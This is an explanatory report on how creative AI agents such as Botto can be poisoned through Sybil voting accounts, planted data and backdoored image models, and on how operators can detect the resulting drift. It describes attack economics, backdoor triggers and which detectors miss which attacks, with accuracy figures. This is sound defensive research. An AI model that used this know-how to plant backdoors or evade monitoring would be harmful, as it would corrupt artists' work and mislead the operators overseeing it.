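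The tested defences did poorly. Six statistical detectors each caught fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 1% of clean ones. When set to flag 5%, the best caught 24%. A safety filter reduced the share of pictures with blood from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all pictures. Safety filters did almost nothing about strawberries or eyeglasses, which aren't unsafe. Unwanted changes to an artist's style would usually look harmless too.

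The attack requires a way to submit pictures for rating and full access to the encoder. Botto's voters control the votes but can't submit pictures, because Botto generates everything they vote on, so they couldn't use the slightly altered images. Botto also doesn't fine-tune its image models, so a corrupted taste model could only choose among pictures the image models already make. With tens of thousands of candidates a week, though, even a rare motif might turn up often enough to fill much of a selection. An agent is much closer to the situation in the experiments if its operator fine-tunes the generator on audience ratings or downloads someone else's preference data.

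### Many voters or many accounts?

Botto's rules make it hard for one large holder to dominate the training. According to Botto's documentation, 500 votes from separate voters for a piece count for more than 2,000 votes from one voter. The project doesn't publish the exact weighting. One formula that fits the example takes the square root of each account's votes for a piece and adds up the results:

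| How 2,000 votes for one piece arrive | Calculation | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| From one account | √2,000 | 45 |
| From 100 accounts, 20 votes each | 100 × √20 | 447 |
| From 2,000 accounts, one vote each | 2,000 × √1 | 2,000 |

Botto's real formula may be quite different, but any rule that favours separate voters in this way rewards someone who splits one set of votes among many accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. The safeguard therefore works only if accounts are difficult or expensive to create, or if the project can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

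A basic Botto account is free. According to *Voting Points (VP)*, Botto's guide to voting, anyone who logs in gets 100 points a week, plus one for each staked token (a token locked into the project). Two thousand free accounts would therefore get 200,000 points between them. A single account would need about 200,000 staked tokens to get as many, which would have cost up to $12,000 at the March 2026 price. If everyone spent all their points on one piece, the square-root formula would give the staked account a weight of 447 and the free accounts a combined weight of 20,000.

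Far fewer free accounts could still influence the vote. Botto's published vote total for early 2026 averages about 15,000 a week. If each vote uses one point, 150 free accounts could cast as many votes as the whole community. They could also target particular images, since voters can choose from the gallery as well as from the pairs they are shown.

Botto has some rules against this. *BIP-51 (V2): Voting Point Reset* (verox.eth, 2024) proposed that members who withdraw their stake during a voting round should lose that round's votes, and that collectibles should stop generating points mid-round. The proposal passed with 97.8% support. These rules make it harder to use the same tokens or collectibles in several accounts in one week, but they don't affect accounts that never held either.

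Reputation scores could make accounts take more time to establish. *BIP-83 (F): Reputation-based rewards*, a later proposal by hudsonsims.eth that members passed, described a trial of "karma" points, which score members' contributions to help Botto assess the feedback it receives. Someone running 150 accounts would then have to earn a reputation for each one. But if karma rewards agreement with other members, it could also reduce the influence of unusual opinions that an artist might need.

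### Disputes over concentrated votes

Besides training Botto, the votes determine which images leave the pool and which work Botto sells each week. In those decisions, the number of points counts in full, so a single wealthy member may have limited influence over what Botto learns but still decide what enters its official body of work.

Botto's members have argued about this for years. The 2024 rule change also made unused points expire every week, to stop members from saving them up and spending them all at once, which the community calls vote dumping. The dispute continued, and *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed capping the points an account can put on one work at 100,000 per round. Its forum version explains that a large enough holder can "effectively decide the weekly mint regardless of broader community preference", and lists less "last-minute single-voter dominance" among its aims.

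Members rejected the cap on 31 May 2026, by 2.12 million tokens to 1.29 million. According to Botto's *Snapshot Votes*, a member's influence in governance votes is proportional to the number of tokens they have staked. The members the cap would have restricted therefore had the most say over it, although the totals don't show how they voted. According to the proposal itself, a holder could get round the cap by using several accounts.

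In the same round of voting, members approved a change that lets some collectors gain more points. *BIP-97* (MannyBotto, 2026) allows a holder of several Pipes, a type of project collectible, to use the 1,575 weekly points from each one. Every Pipe after the first requires an equal number of staked tokens.

In June, MannyBotto (2026) proposed a different approach in *BIP-100*. He wrote that large holders "threaten the integrity of Botto's authorship" if they use their full voting power, and that vote dumping still happened even though many had held back voluntarily. His proposal, which passed without opposition, lets anyone with at least 10,000 staked tokens put their points into a pool and invite other people to vote with those points. Art schools and collectors' groups could then take part without buying tokens.

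If the invited voters make up their own minds, pooling could spread influence more widely and give Botto better feedback. It could also weaken the safeguard in the training, because the system credits each pooled vote to the member who casts it. BIP-100 treats a pool as one account when it calculates rewards, but it doesn't specify how the training should count the votes. Suppose a holder puts 100,000 points into a pool, and 1,000 members each spend 100 of them on the same piece. If the training counts each member separately, the square-root formula gives them a combined weight of 10,000, compared with 316 for the holder voting alone. That may be reasonable if the members are real people who agree, but not if the holder owns all the accounts.

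Members don't agree on who issued all the points. In *BIP-103*, MannyBotto (2026) complains that the project created nine sets of access passes without the community's approval, each pass worth 700 points a week. Another set, which the community had approved, was meant to represent tokens held by the auction site SuperRare. Its 471 passes generate up to 1,225 points each a week, or about 577,000 in total (the proposal gives 567,975, apparently an arithmetic slip). MannyBotto proposed reducing each of these passes to one point, since SuperRare could now use a pool instead.

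These records show that a few people can have a large effect on which works Botto releases, and that members haven't agreed on how much influence is too much. None of the records describes a deliberate attempt to corrupt Botto's style.

### How an image model wins or loses its place

Votes also decide which image models Botto keeps. A new model starts with 15% of the voting pool, about 158 of 1,050 images. After that, according to Botto's documentation, each model's share of the 350 new images follows its share of unique votes, which depends on how many people vote rather than how many points they spend. The project drops a model whose share falls below 5% and doesn't recover in the voting, though members can decide to bring it back.

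This rule turns small differences into large ones. If a new model's images get 10% fewer votes each than the others, the ratio of its share to everyone else's shrinks by 10% each week. The ratio starts at 15 to 85, and a share of 5% means 5 to 95. The model falls below that after n weeks, where

(15/85) × 0.9ⁿ < 5/95, so n = 12

With 20% fewer votes, it takes six weeks. The real decline would probably be slower, because images from earlier weeks stay in the pool and collect votes too.

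A group of voters could therefore remove a model they dislike within a 13-week period by consistently preferring the others by a modest margin. For poisoning, it is more worrying if somebody tampers with a model so that it makes unusually appealing pictures, because sincere voters will then increase its share.

### How a small bias builds up

The same arithmetic applies to styles if an agent adjusts them in a similar way. Imagine an agent that works equally in two styles, and suppose voters favour one by 10% in every round. Each round multiplies the odds of that style by 1.1. After 24 rounds the odds have gone from 1 to 1 to

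1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8 to 1

which is a share of 91%. This is an illustration, not a forecast for Botto, whose taste model and prompt generator respond to votes in a more complicated way.

Botto deliberately includes some unfamiliar images, which should limit the effect. The last column below assumes that the agent splits 10% of each round evenly between the two styles, regardless of the votes.

| Round | Favoured style's share, votes only | Favoured style's share, with 10% split evenly |
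|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 64% | 60% |
| 12 | 76% | 65% |
| 18 | 85% | 67% |
| 24 | 91% | 68% |

The favoured style eventually takes over completely without the even split, but its share levels off at about 68% with it. A small amount of work therefore protects surprisingly well, as long as it ignores the votes. If the agent chooses its "unfamiliar" pictures with the same biased taste model, it loses much of the benefit.

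A 10% advantage doesn't take many accounts either. At 15,000 votes a week, each of the two styles would start with about 7,500, so 750 extra votes would give one of them that advantage. Eight free accounts could supply those votes if the agent counted them in full. As the style grew, a 10% advantage would take more votes, but 14 accounts would still be enough in the last round.

The way Botto displays images may add to this. Once an image has more than ten views, Botto scores it by the percentage of views that led to a vote. It shows high-scoring images 80% of the time and low-scoring ones 20%. Each vote changes the score a lot at first (by about nine percentage points when an image has 11 views), so a few early votes could affect how many people see the image later.

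Other factors work against this drift. Voters may tire of a style they see every week, Botto changes its theme every 13 weeks, and new members bring different tastes. A campaign would have to keep overcoming all of these, whereas the calculation assumes a steady 10%.

Sincere votes can narrow a style as much as fake ones can. In Verse's *Is Botto's art any good?*, a panel discussed a project in which the community guided Botto's code-based drawings, cutting more than 600 programs to 22. Noah Bolanowski, a collector who took part, called the output "largely a reflection of the voting audience". He said people sometimes pushed the same work in opposite directions, which seemed to confuse the system. The artist Bjørn Staal compared the process to design by committee and doubted that it leads to interesting art. Simon Hudson, who works on Botto, saw an evolving but consistent aesthetic.

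### Models that train on their own output

Some agents could go further than Botto and train on their own past work. Researchers have studied the result, usually called model collapse, mostly in models without an audience.

A model learns from a limited sample, so rare styles can disappear by chance. If 1% of an agent's pictures are woodcuts and the next version trains on 100 randomly chosen pictures, the sample has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no woodcuts. In that case, neither the new version nor any version trained on its output has woodcuts to learn from.

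Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. In their best-known example, a passage about medieval architecture became a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth generation. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

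Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) found similar problems with images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. Without enough new real pictures in each round of training, either quality or variety declined. Keeping the same original pictures throughout only delayed the decline. Picking the better-looking outputs for the next round preserved quality but reduced variety faster, which matters for an artist because curators make the same kind of selection.

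Ferbach and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics of that choice in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, people pick their favourite from several generated pictures, and the next version trains on the winners. If p_t(x) is the probability that version t makes picture x, and people choose from a very large number of candidates, then

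p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r over version t's pictures)

where r is the same kind of score as before. This is the two-style example in a general form. A style whose pictures have an e^r 10% higher than the other's gains 10% in odds each round. In a direct vote between the two, that is a preference of only 52.4% to 47.6%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average score keeps rising while the differences in score disappear, until the model makes only what people like best. Mixing in real data at every step keeps the process stable.

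The meaning of "best" depends on who votes. If false accounts have shaped r, the same proof describes a model that gradually becomes very good at producing what those accounts vote for.

The main reply to the collapse papers is that developers normally keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 24 generations it is 24 times the original. If the developer keeps everything, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. In experiments, language, image and molecule models also deteriorated when new data replaced the old, but stayed stable when the old data was kept.

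Keeping all the data also means that each round of training uses more data and takes more compute. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore kept all the data but trained models on a fixed-size sample of it. The models got worse slowly, without a sudden collapse. An operator with a limited budget can probably avoid the worst outcome by saving the original data, but may still need to give it extra weight in training.

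These results are about accidental loss. Keeping old data helps less against poisoning, because the archive keeps the poisoned pictures too.

### Loops that leave the image model unchanged

Botto's image models can't collapse in this way because the project never trains them on Botto's pictures. Botto's feedback loop runs through its prompts, selection, memory and the old images it reuses as starting points.

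The output of a loop between models can become less varied even when none of the models is being trained. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze and colleagues (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture and a second model describe it, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 of these sequences for 100 rounds each. The pictures ended up in about 12 familiar types, such as lighthouses, grand interiors and cities at night, however varied the starting prompts were. There were no votes or attacks, and the models apparently drifted towards whatever was easiest for them to draw and describe.

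Botto's newer reasoning process also rewrites its prompt after each picture, but it usually stops after ten attempts and starts each session from a new hypothesis. The older process adds random words to every prompt, which should help keep the work varied.

Whether Botto's archive of some 7 million unshown pictures limits or reinforces a bias depends on how Botto picks its starting images. If it draws them evenly from the archive, 24 weeks of biased work (about 1.2 million pictures) would make up only about 17% of the pool, so the earlier pictures would limit the drift in style, much as original data limits degradation in the collapse experiments. If it draws mainly from recent or popular pictures, the archive would reinforce the bias.

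An operator who discovers a voting campaign can retrain more easily than the developer of a poisoned base model, because a taste model is small and its training data consists of the agent's own voting records. The operator could delete the suspicious votes and retrain the model. The honest votes cast during the campaign would be harder to repair, because people could choose only among the pictures the biased model had shown them.

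## How can poisoned drift be detected and told apart from artistic change?

An operator can detect drift by running the same tests on an agent every week and comparing the results with a fixed earlier reference, one subject or style at a time. Averages over all subjects tend to hide the damage from poisoning. In one experiment, a backdoor for black-and-white pictures shifted a model's text vectors nine times as much for ordinary black-and-white prompts as for unrelated ones. The tests can't identify why an agent has changed, because a new image model, a new theme and a poisoned file can all affect the measurements in the same way. To find the cause, the operator has to put old components back one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from image generators, and nobody appears to have tried the full procedure on a creative agent.

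### Why averages hide local damage

To check whether a tampered model still works normally, researchers usually average its scores over a broad mix of prompts. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues, for example, uses FID and CLIP scores. Suppose 1% of the prompts ask for black-and-white pictures, and tampering lowers their CLIP score from 30 to 20. If every other prompt still scores 30, the overall average falls only to 29.9.

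In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) looked for this kind of damage with a set of tests called SEMAD (semantic alignment and drift). They used Rickrolling, the attack that retrains a model's text encoder, to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce black-and-white pictures when a prompt contained a trigger. They then wrote 120 prompts that asked for that style without the trigger, combining 20 subjects with six descriptions such as "grayscale photo", and 120 control prompts with neutral words such as "photo".

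One SEMAD test compares the text encoders. For a prompt x, the drift score is

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_suspect(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_suspect(x) are the vectors from the clean and suspect encoders. The score has the same form as the earlier measure of memory drift. Chen and Zhu repeated the test with triggers for blurry pictures and for dogs, again leaving the trigger out of the prompts.

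| What the trigger was meant to produce | Average drift on related prompts, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white pictures | 9.43 times |
| Blurry pictures | 3.17 times |
| A dog | 1.50 times |

The other test compares pictures. For each prompt, the clean and suspect models start from the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, so any difference comes from the weights. A separate, clean CLIP model then scores both pictures against the prompt:

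Δs(x) = s(x, I_suspect) − s(x, I_clean)

Earlier work on Rickrolling had reported that the average score fell slightly, from about 0.30 to 0.28. On black-and-white prompts, the fall reached 0.10, a third of the clean score, while the controls showed almost no fall. In one example, a request for a black-and-white photo of a cat produced a colour picture.

The dog backdoor caused no significant change in CLIP scores (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that it still harmed the worst-affected prompts, but the evidence is weak. Scores fell by at least 0.026 for the worst 5% of dog-related prompts, compared with 0.023 for the controls. Among the worst 1%, scores fell slightly more for the controls.

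Their explanation for the spread of damage is that the attack has two conflicting aims. It pulls prompts with the trigger towards the target style while trying to leave ordinary prompts where they were. The target's own vector hardly moves, but the vectors around it get stretched. To measure the stretching, they took a prompt x₀ and several close variants xᵢ and averaged

|Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)| / |f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)|

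where Δf is the change in a prompt's vector between the clean and suspect encoders. Black-and-white prompts scored higher than controls, which means that small changes in wording made a larger difference to the damage. An agent that works in a narrow style and keeps rewording similar prompts could therefore get erratic results long before anyone uses the trigger.

The effect on related prompts also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. These prompts barely changed in a version that trained only the encoder's vector for one placeholder word. Chen and Zhu left attacks on the denoiser for future work.

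SEMAD's main limitation is that it needs a clean reference model. An operator who downloads a modified version of a public model can compare it with the original, but if someone poisoned the model before its first release, there is no clean copy. Comparing the current model with an older one would then show only what changed between the two. The direct vector comparison also requires encoders of the same design, so an agent that moves from Stable Diffusion to Flux.1 would have to rely on comparing the two models' pictures.

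Chen and Zhu argue that the usual remedy for a poisoned model, editing it so that the trigger has no effect, leaves the other distorted vectors unchanged. Reloading clean weights is safer.

### A monitoring routine

An operator could adapt SEMAD's approach to a whole agent as follows.

1. Freeze a reference. On a date when there is no sign of trouble, save the agent's models, memory and taste model, along with several hundred of its pictures.
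2. Run the same prompts with the same seeds every week, and again whenever a component changes.
3. Measure style with a model that isn't part of the agent. A taste model that has learned from fake votes would approve of exactly the pictures those votes favoured.
4. Score each recurring subject and style separately, and keep the overall average as an extra check.
5. Keep a dated log of intended changes, such as new models and themes, and write each entry before the change takes effect.

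The weekly test requires 2,400 pictures, from 120 prompts for each of 20 subjects and styles. This is about 3% of Botto's maximum weekly output.

If nobody has changed the image model's files or settings, the same prompt and seed should give practically the same picture. The results of this part of the test will therefore stay nearly constant until somebody swaps a model or style file, and then change abruptly. They will show gradual drift in the generator only if the agent keeps training it.

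In an agent like Botto, gradual drift is more likely to come from the memory, the prompts or the votes, and each needs its own fixed test. The operator can give the language model the same brief every week and compare the prompts it writes. The operator can also have the taste model rescore the same 1,000 old pictures. If its scores for the green ones rise every week, the taste model has changed.

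Fixed tests cover only what somebody thought to include, so the operator should also measure a random sample of the agent's ordinary output. Waiting for viewers to complain is a poor substitute. *Measuring What Persists* (2026), a paper on conversational agents, describes human ratings of whether an agent still sounds right as a lagging indicator. The ratings fall only after the behaviour has been changing for a while.

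### Measuring style

Researchers have no single agreed measure of style. *DiffSim* (2024) describes artistic style as a collection of features, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. If two artists share a palette but compose their pictures differently, a measure of colour would rate their styles as similar, while a measure of composition would not.

One option is a model trained specifically to compare styles. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) presents Contrastive Style Descriptors, which turn a picture into a vector. The model learns to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. The alterations preserve style, so the model learns to ignore other differences. It also learns from labels that some pictures share. The style similarity of two pictures is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

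DiffSim instead makes the comparison with an existing diffusion model, without further training. If that model is the agent's own poisoned base model, the poisoning could distort the measurement, so a separate clean model is a better choice.

Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) compared several measures with the artists' own judgement in *The Art That Poses Back*. Twelve artists each supplied three works, and ChatGPT made two pastiches of each, intended to keep the artist's style but change the composition and concept. The researchers then used five vision models to measure the cosine distance between each original and its pastiches.

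| Model | What it mainly responds to | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| AdaIN-Style | Colour and texture | 0.063 |
| CLIP | Subject and concept | 0.197 |
| ResNet50 | Category of artistic style | 0.454 |
| DINOv2 | Fine detail and composition | 0.463 |
| VGG19 | General visual appearance | 0.674 |

Dinu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT copied colour and texture well but composition badly. The table alone is weak evidence for this because each model has its own scale. A distance of 0.063 might be small or fairly ordinary for AdaIN-Style, depending on how far apart it places unrelated pictures. The prompt also asked for a different composition.

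The study's correlations are more useful for monitoring. For every pair of models, the measured distances between pastiches and their originals correlated only moderately, at 0.54 to 0.60. Squaring these correlations suggests that one model's distances account for only about a third of the variation in another's. An operator who tracks a single measure could therefore miss a real change. Dinu and colleagues recommend a "style dashboard" that shows several measures side by side, and suggest using it to plot an artist's works and follow their development.

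The artists gave the pastiches an average of 3.58 out of 10 for how well they captured their visual language and style. Tom Chamberlain, who builds up drawings from marks he repeatedly erases and redraws, said the pastiches made him want "more hand, more touch". The study covers only twelve artists and one image generator, but it shows that a picture can have the right colours and still look wrong to the artist it imitates.

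A creative agent may have no such person. The nearest substitute is probably a few people who have followed its work for years. They could look at undated old and new pictures made from the same brief and try to pick out the new ones. If they can't do better than chance, the measured drift may not matter much to viewers yet.

### How slow drift becomes visible

In a hypothetical example, an agent adds 350 pictures to its voting pool each week, as Botto does. A style model scores each picture's similarity to the frozen reference. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and poisoning lowers their average by 0.002 a week.

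A weekly average has a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.08/√350 ≈ 0.0043. For the difference between two weekly averages, the standard error is

√2 × 0.0043 ≈ 0.0060

| Week | Total fall in similarity | Difference from the previous week, in standard errors | Difference from the baseline week, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
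| 10 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 3.3 |

An operator who compares each week only with the one before will never see a change larger than random noise. The difference from the frozen baseline reaches 3.3 standard errors by week 10, and chance alone would produce a fall that large only about once in 2,000 comparisons. If the operator saves 3,500 reference pictures for the baseline instead of 350, the difference should pass three standard errors in week 7.

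A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is how far week t's average falls below the baseline, measured in standard errors of a weekly average. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary noise from building up. The total S starts at 0 and can't go below it, and the test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h, often 5.

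In the example above, a CUSUM with these settings should raise the alarm in about week 6, if the operator has enough reference pictures to know the baseline precisely. That is only a week earlier than a simple rule that raises the alarm when a single weekly average falls three standard errors below the baseline. If similarity instead drops once by 0.004 and stays there, the CUSUM would take about 12 weeks on average, compared with about 51 for the simple rule.

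When nothing has really changed, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 18 years. Lowering h to 4 makes it respond faster but produces a false alarm every six or seven years. With h at 5, an operator who tests 50 subjects and styles separately can expect a false alarm about every 19 weeks. That is manageable if the first response to an alarm is to repeat the test with new pictures.

These calculations assume that the pictures are independent, but an artist's pictures probably aren't. Suppose the choice of subjects adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weekly average. The difference at week 10 is then only 1.3 standard errors instead of 3.3, which is no longer convincing. Fixed prompts avoid this problem because the subjects stay the same.

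Planned changes, such as Botto's 13-week themes, could also set off alarms. Resetting the baseline after every theme would stop these alarms but would also hide any drift that carries over between themes. The operator can instead keep a separate baseline for each theme alongside the permanent one. If the log of planned changes is public, as some of Botto's records are, an attacker could also time the poisoning to coincide with a new model.

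### Detectors for hidden triggers

Weekly tests will probably never include an attacker's secret trigger. Filters on training data and retrieved text are meant to keep poison out. Because the model may already contain it, backdoor detectors examine each prompt as the model processes it and flag any that produce unusual behaviour.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, base their detector on the cross-attention maps that link words to parts of a picture. Normally the maps differ because "cat" and "garden" belong in different places. A trigger tends to dominate, so the other words' maps begin to resemble its own. The simpler version of T2IShield measures how far the L maps lie from their average M̄:

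F = (1/L) · Σᵢ |Mᵢ − M̄|

If F is below a threshold, the maps are similar enough to suggest that the prompt contains a trigger. To find the trigger, T2IShield splits the prompt in half, keeps the half that still produces nearly the same image as the full prompt, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues reported an F1 score of 88.9% for detecting prompts with triggers and 86.4% for finding the trigger itself. F1 combines the share of triggers that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

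Later detectors use other signs. DAA, from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tracks how attention changes across denoising steps instead of averaging it over them. NaviT2I masks the prompt's words one at a time and measures how the model's internal activity changes. UFID alters the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures remain unusually similar.

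*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these detectors with its own, SET, which weakens or strengthens the model's attention and records how much its output shifts. SET learns the normal range of shifts from 1,000 clean prompts, so it needs no examples of the attack. The table gives each detector's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Where a detector had two versions, the table uses the one with the higher average. Half the test prompts contained triggers, so guessing would score 50%.

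| Detector | Rickrolling | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 98.4% | 97.0% | 49.7% | 49.2% |
| DAA | 94.3% | 98.0% | 65.0% | 48.6% |
| NaviT2I | 88.2% | 93.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| UFID | 50.1% | 50.1% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| SET | 97.9% | 99.3% | 65.1% | 64.9% |

The IBA attack uses sentence structure as its trigger, so there is no odd word to find. The older detectors did about as well as guessing on it. SET did better but still misclassified more than a third of the prompts. It gave a random triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a random clean one 93% of the time, so much of the problem was its threshold for flagging a prompt. An operator who has never seen the attack has no easy way to choose a better threshold.

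A newer detector, NDDL, learns how attention, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise normally change from one denoising step to the next. It flags a prompt when the actual changes differ too much from its predictions. Li, Liu and colleagues report 96.8% to 99% accuracy against five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). One of these attacks, MasqLoRA, hides its backdoor in a style file. Accuracy fell to 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer design. The tests did not include IBA.

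The NDDL paper also reports much higher scores for some of the older detectors than the SET tests did. Against EvilEdit, T2IShield scores 85.3% in the NDDL paper and 49.7% in the SET tests, while NaviT2I scores 94.8% and 61.2%. Both teams used "beautiful cat" as the trigger, but their model versions and prompt collections differed. Because the scores vary this much, an operator should test a detector on the agent's own prompts before relying on a published figure.

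Detectors are particularly weak at catching changes of style, which may be the most damaging kind of change for an artist. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that T2IShield and UFID were less effective when a backdoor changed only a picture's style, because the main content stayed the same.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. A detector that catches 99% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of clean prompts would raise about 700 false alarms a week for an agent that makes 70,000 pictures in that time. If triggers activated 30 times that week, as in the earlier estimate for a model with 500 backdoors, only about one alarm in 24 would be real.

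An operator can still use those alarms to look for trigger words. NDDL replaces the words in a flagged prompt one at a time with words that carry little meaning and checks whether the suspicion score falls. In tests on different kinds of trigger, it identified every trigger word in 89% to 99% of prompts. False alarms should involve many different words, so a word or phrase that recurs across alarms is worth investigating.

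T2IShield, SET and NDDL all need access to the model's internals, so they can't check a model that a company offers only through an online service. UFID can, but it did poorly in the SET tests. None of these detectors looks for slow changes caused by votes or memory.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single score for drift in a system of several cooperating language-model agents. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four groups of three:

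ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B

R measures response consistency, T tool use, C coordination between agents, and B behaviour such as output length and how often people have to step in. Each is the average of its three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The system calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

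The index is based on Rath's simulations of 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, not on deployed agents. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but that figure depends on the simulation's assumptions and is weak evidence of how soon a real agent would drift.

A combined score can also hide local damage, just as an average CLIP score can. One of the three measures in R is the similarity of outputs over time. If that similarity fell from 1 to 0 while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would drop only to 0.90, well above the alarm level. An operator who adapts the index to an artist should check each of the 12 measures separately.

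The index also treats the agent's earliest behaviour as correct. In the simulation, the most effective single remedy was to add examples from the baseline period to the agent's prompts, which reduced drift by 70%. This is sensible for an accounting system, but it would keep returning an artistic agent to its first pictures.

Temporal coherence may be a less restrictive standard that suits artists better. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines it as logical consistency across memory, context and intent, and lists it among five dimensions for judging how far a system counts as an agent. An artist can change style completely and remain coherent in this sense, as long as the new work follows from what the artist remembers and intends.

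### Finding the cause with rollback tests

An alarm from any of these tests is a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of an attack. In the pastiche experiment, ChatGPT made a picture in the style of Philip Patkowitsch that unexpectedly included a version of a painting by another participant, Ion Grigorescu. ChatGPT had already made pastiches of several artists' work, so the painting may have carried over from earlier in the session. On an agent's feed, it might have looked like a planted motif. Repeating the request in a new conversation would be a simple way to check whether the earlier session was the cause.

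The pattern of change can suggest where to look first, but it can't establish whether poisoning was the cause. A new base model will probably affect many subjects at once, while poisoning aimed at one word should mostly affect that word and related words. But a new theme can also concentrate on a few subjects, and sincere voters can push a single style. Poisoning hundreds of words at once can damage the whole model, so a broad change doesn't rule out poisoning.

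A rollback test gives stronger evidence. The operator replaces one component with an older copy, keeps everything else the same and measures the pictures again. This test could be applied to the harbour painter from the memory example, whose palette turned from grey to green after a false newsletter item. Suppose its average similarity to the reference fell from 0.80 in January to 0.72 in July. Over the same period, the operator installed a new image model, switched style files and retrained the taste model. The figures below are invented.

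| Version tested | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All January components | 0.80 |
| All July components | 0.72 |
| July, with January's image model | 0.73 |
| July, with January's style file | 0.72 |
| July, with January's taste model | 0.72 |
| July, with January's memory | 0.79 |

With 350 pictures per test and the same variation as before, differences have a standard error of about 0.006. The gain of 0.01 from the old image model could be chance. The gain of 0.07 from the old memory is too large to be chance, so the operator can look for the cause in the memory.

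Rolling back one component at a time can miss a cause if two components carry the same change. Suppose the harbour painter also uses its recent pictures as starting points. Restoring the old memory leaves the green pictures in place, and restoring the old pictures leaves the false notes about the palette, so the work may stay much the same after either rollback. The operator can then add one July component at a time to the January version. The July memory and the July pictures would each turn the work green.

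The most thorough approach is to test every combination. Five components with two versions each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Making 350 pictures for each combination requires 11,200 pictures, far fewer than Botto can make in a week.

The same idea can narrow the search inside a component. If one bad entry among 15,000 causes the change, the operator can remove half the entries, test again and keep halving the suspect group, which takes about 14 rounds. This works less well if the agent has already written notes based on the entry, because the operator would have to remove those at the same time.

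Rollback tests can identify the component or entry that caused a change, but they can't show whether someone put it there deliberately. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as a group of voting accounts created on the same day or a style file that doesn't match the publisher's copy.

The agent's own explanation isn't enough either, because the harbour painter would log green as its signature colour. Stronger evidence of artistic change would be a logged decision that predates the new work, a rollback test that traces the change to that decision, and sources for the decision that hold up when checked. Even then, undetected poisoned material could have influenced the decision.

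Some components are hard to roll back. A company may withdraw an old version of an online model, and an operator can't undo the influence of pictures that voters have already seen.

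## What can provenance records show about work made by a poisoned agent?

Provenance records can show who released a work and whether anyone has changed the file since, but a poisoned agent's work can pass both checks. Records of the agent's data, models and votes are more useful for finding a cause, although a signed dataset can still be poisoned. In tests, a method for tracing bad answers found nearly all the planted texts in question-answering systems, while the best method for image generators missed about 40% of planted pictures. One attack made a model reproduce pictures that did not appear whole in its training set. EU law requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated pictures, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the public about poisoning.

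### How a C2PA manifest works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a widely used standard for content provenance, and *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3 of that standard. A Content Credential, also called a manifest, is a signed block of data that an image file can contain.

Suppose the harbour painter from the earlier examples, whose palette turned green after a false newsletter item, releases a picture with a manifest. The painter's software would build the manifest in five steps.

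1. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited". Others can name ingredients, which may be an earlier version of the picture, another picture that forms part of it, or an input such as the prompt.
2. It calculates a hash, a short number that changes completely if even one pixel changes. This "hard binding" ties the manifest to the file.
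3. It combines references to all the assertions, including the hash, into a single claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate from a recognised authority lets other people check the signature.
5. It can ask an independent service for a time-stamp, which confirms that the picture and manifest existed at that moment. Without one, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

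According to C2PA (2025), the specification has 20 standard assertions, but only the list of actions and the hard binding are compulsory.

A viewer's software then checks two things:

H(picture) = h and Verify(public key, claim, signature) = true

H is the hash function and h is the hash in the manifest. The software also checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list. None of these checks involves the agent's weights, memory or votes.

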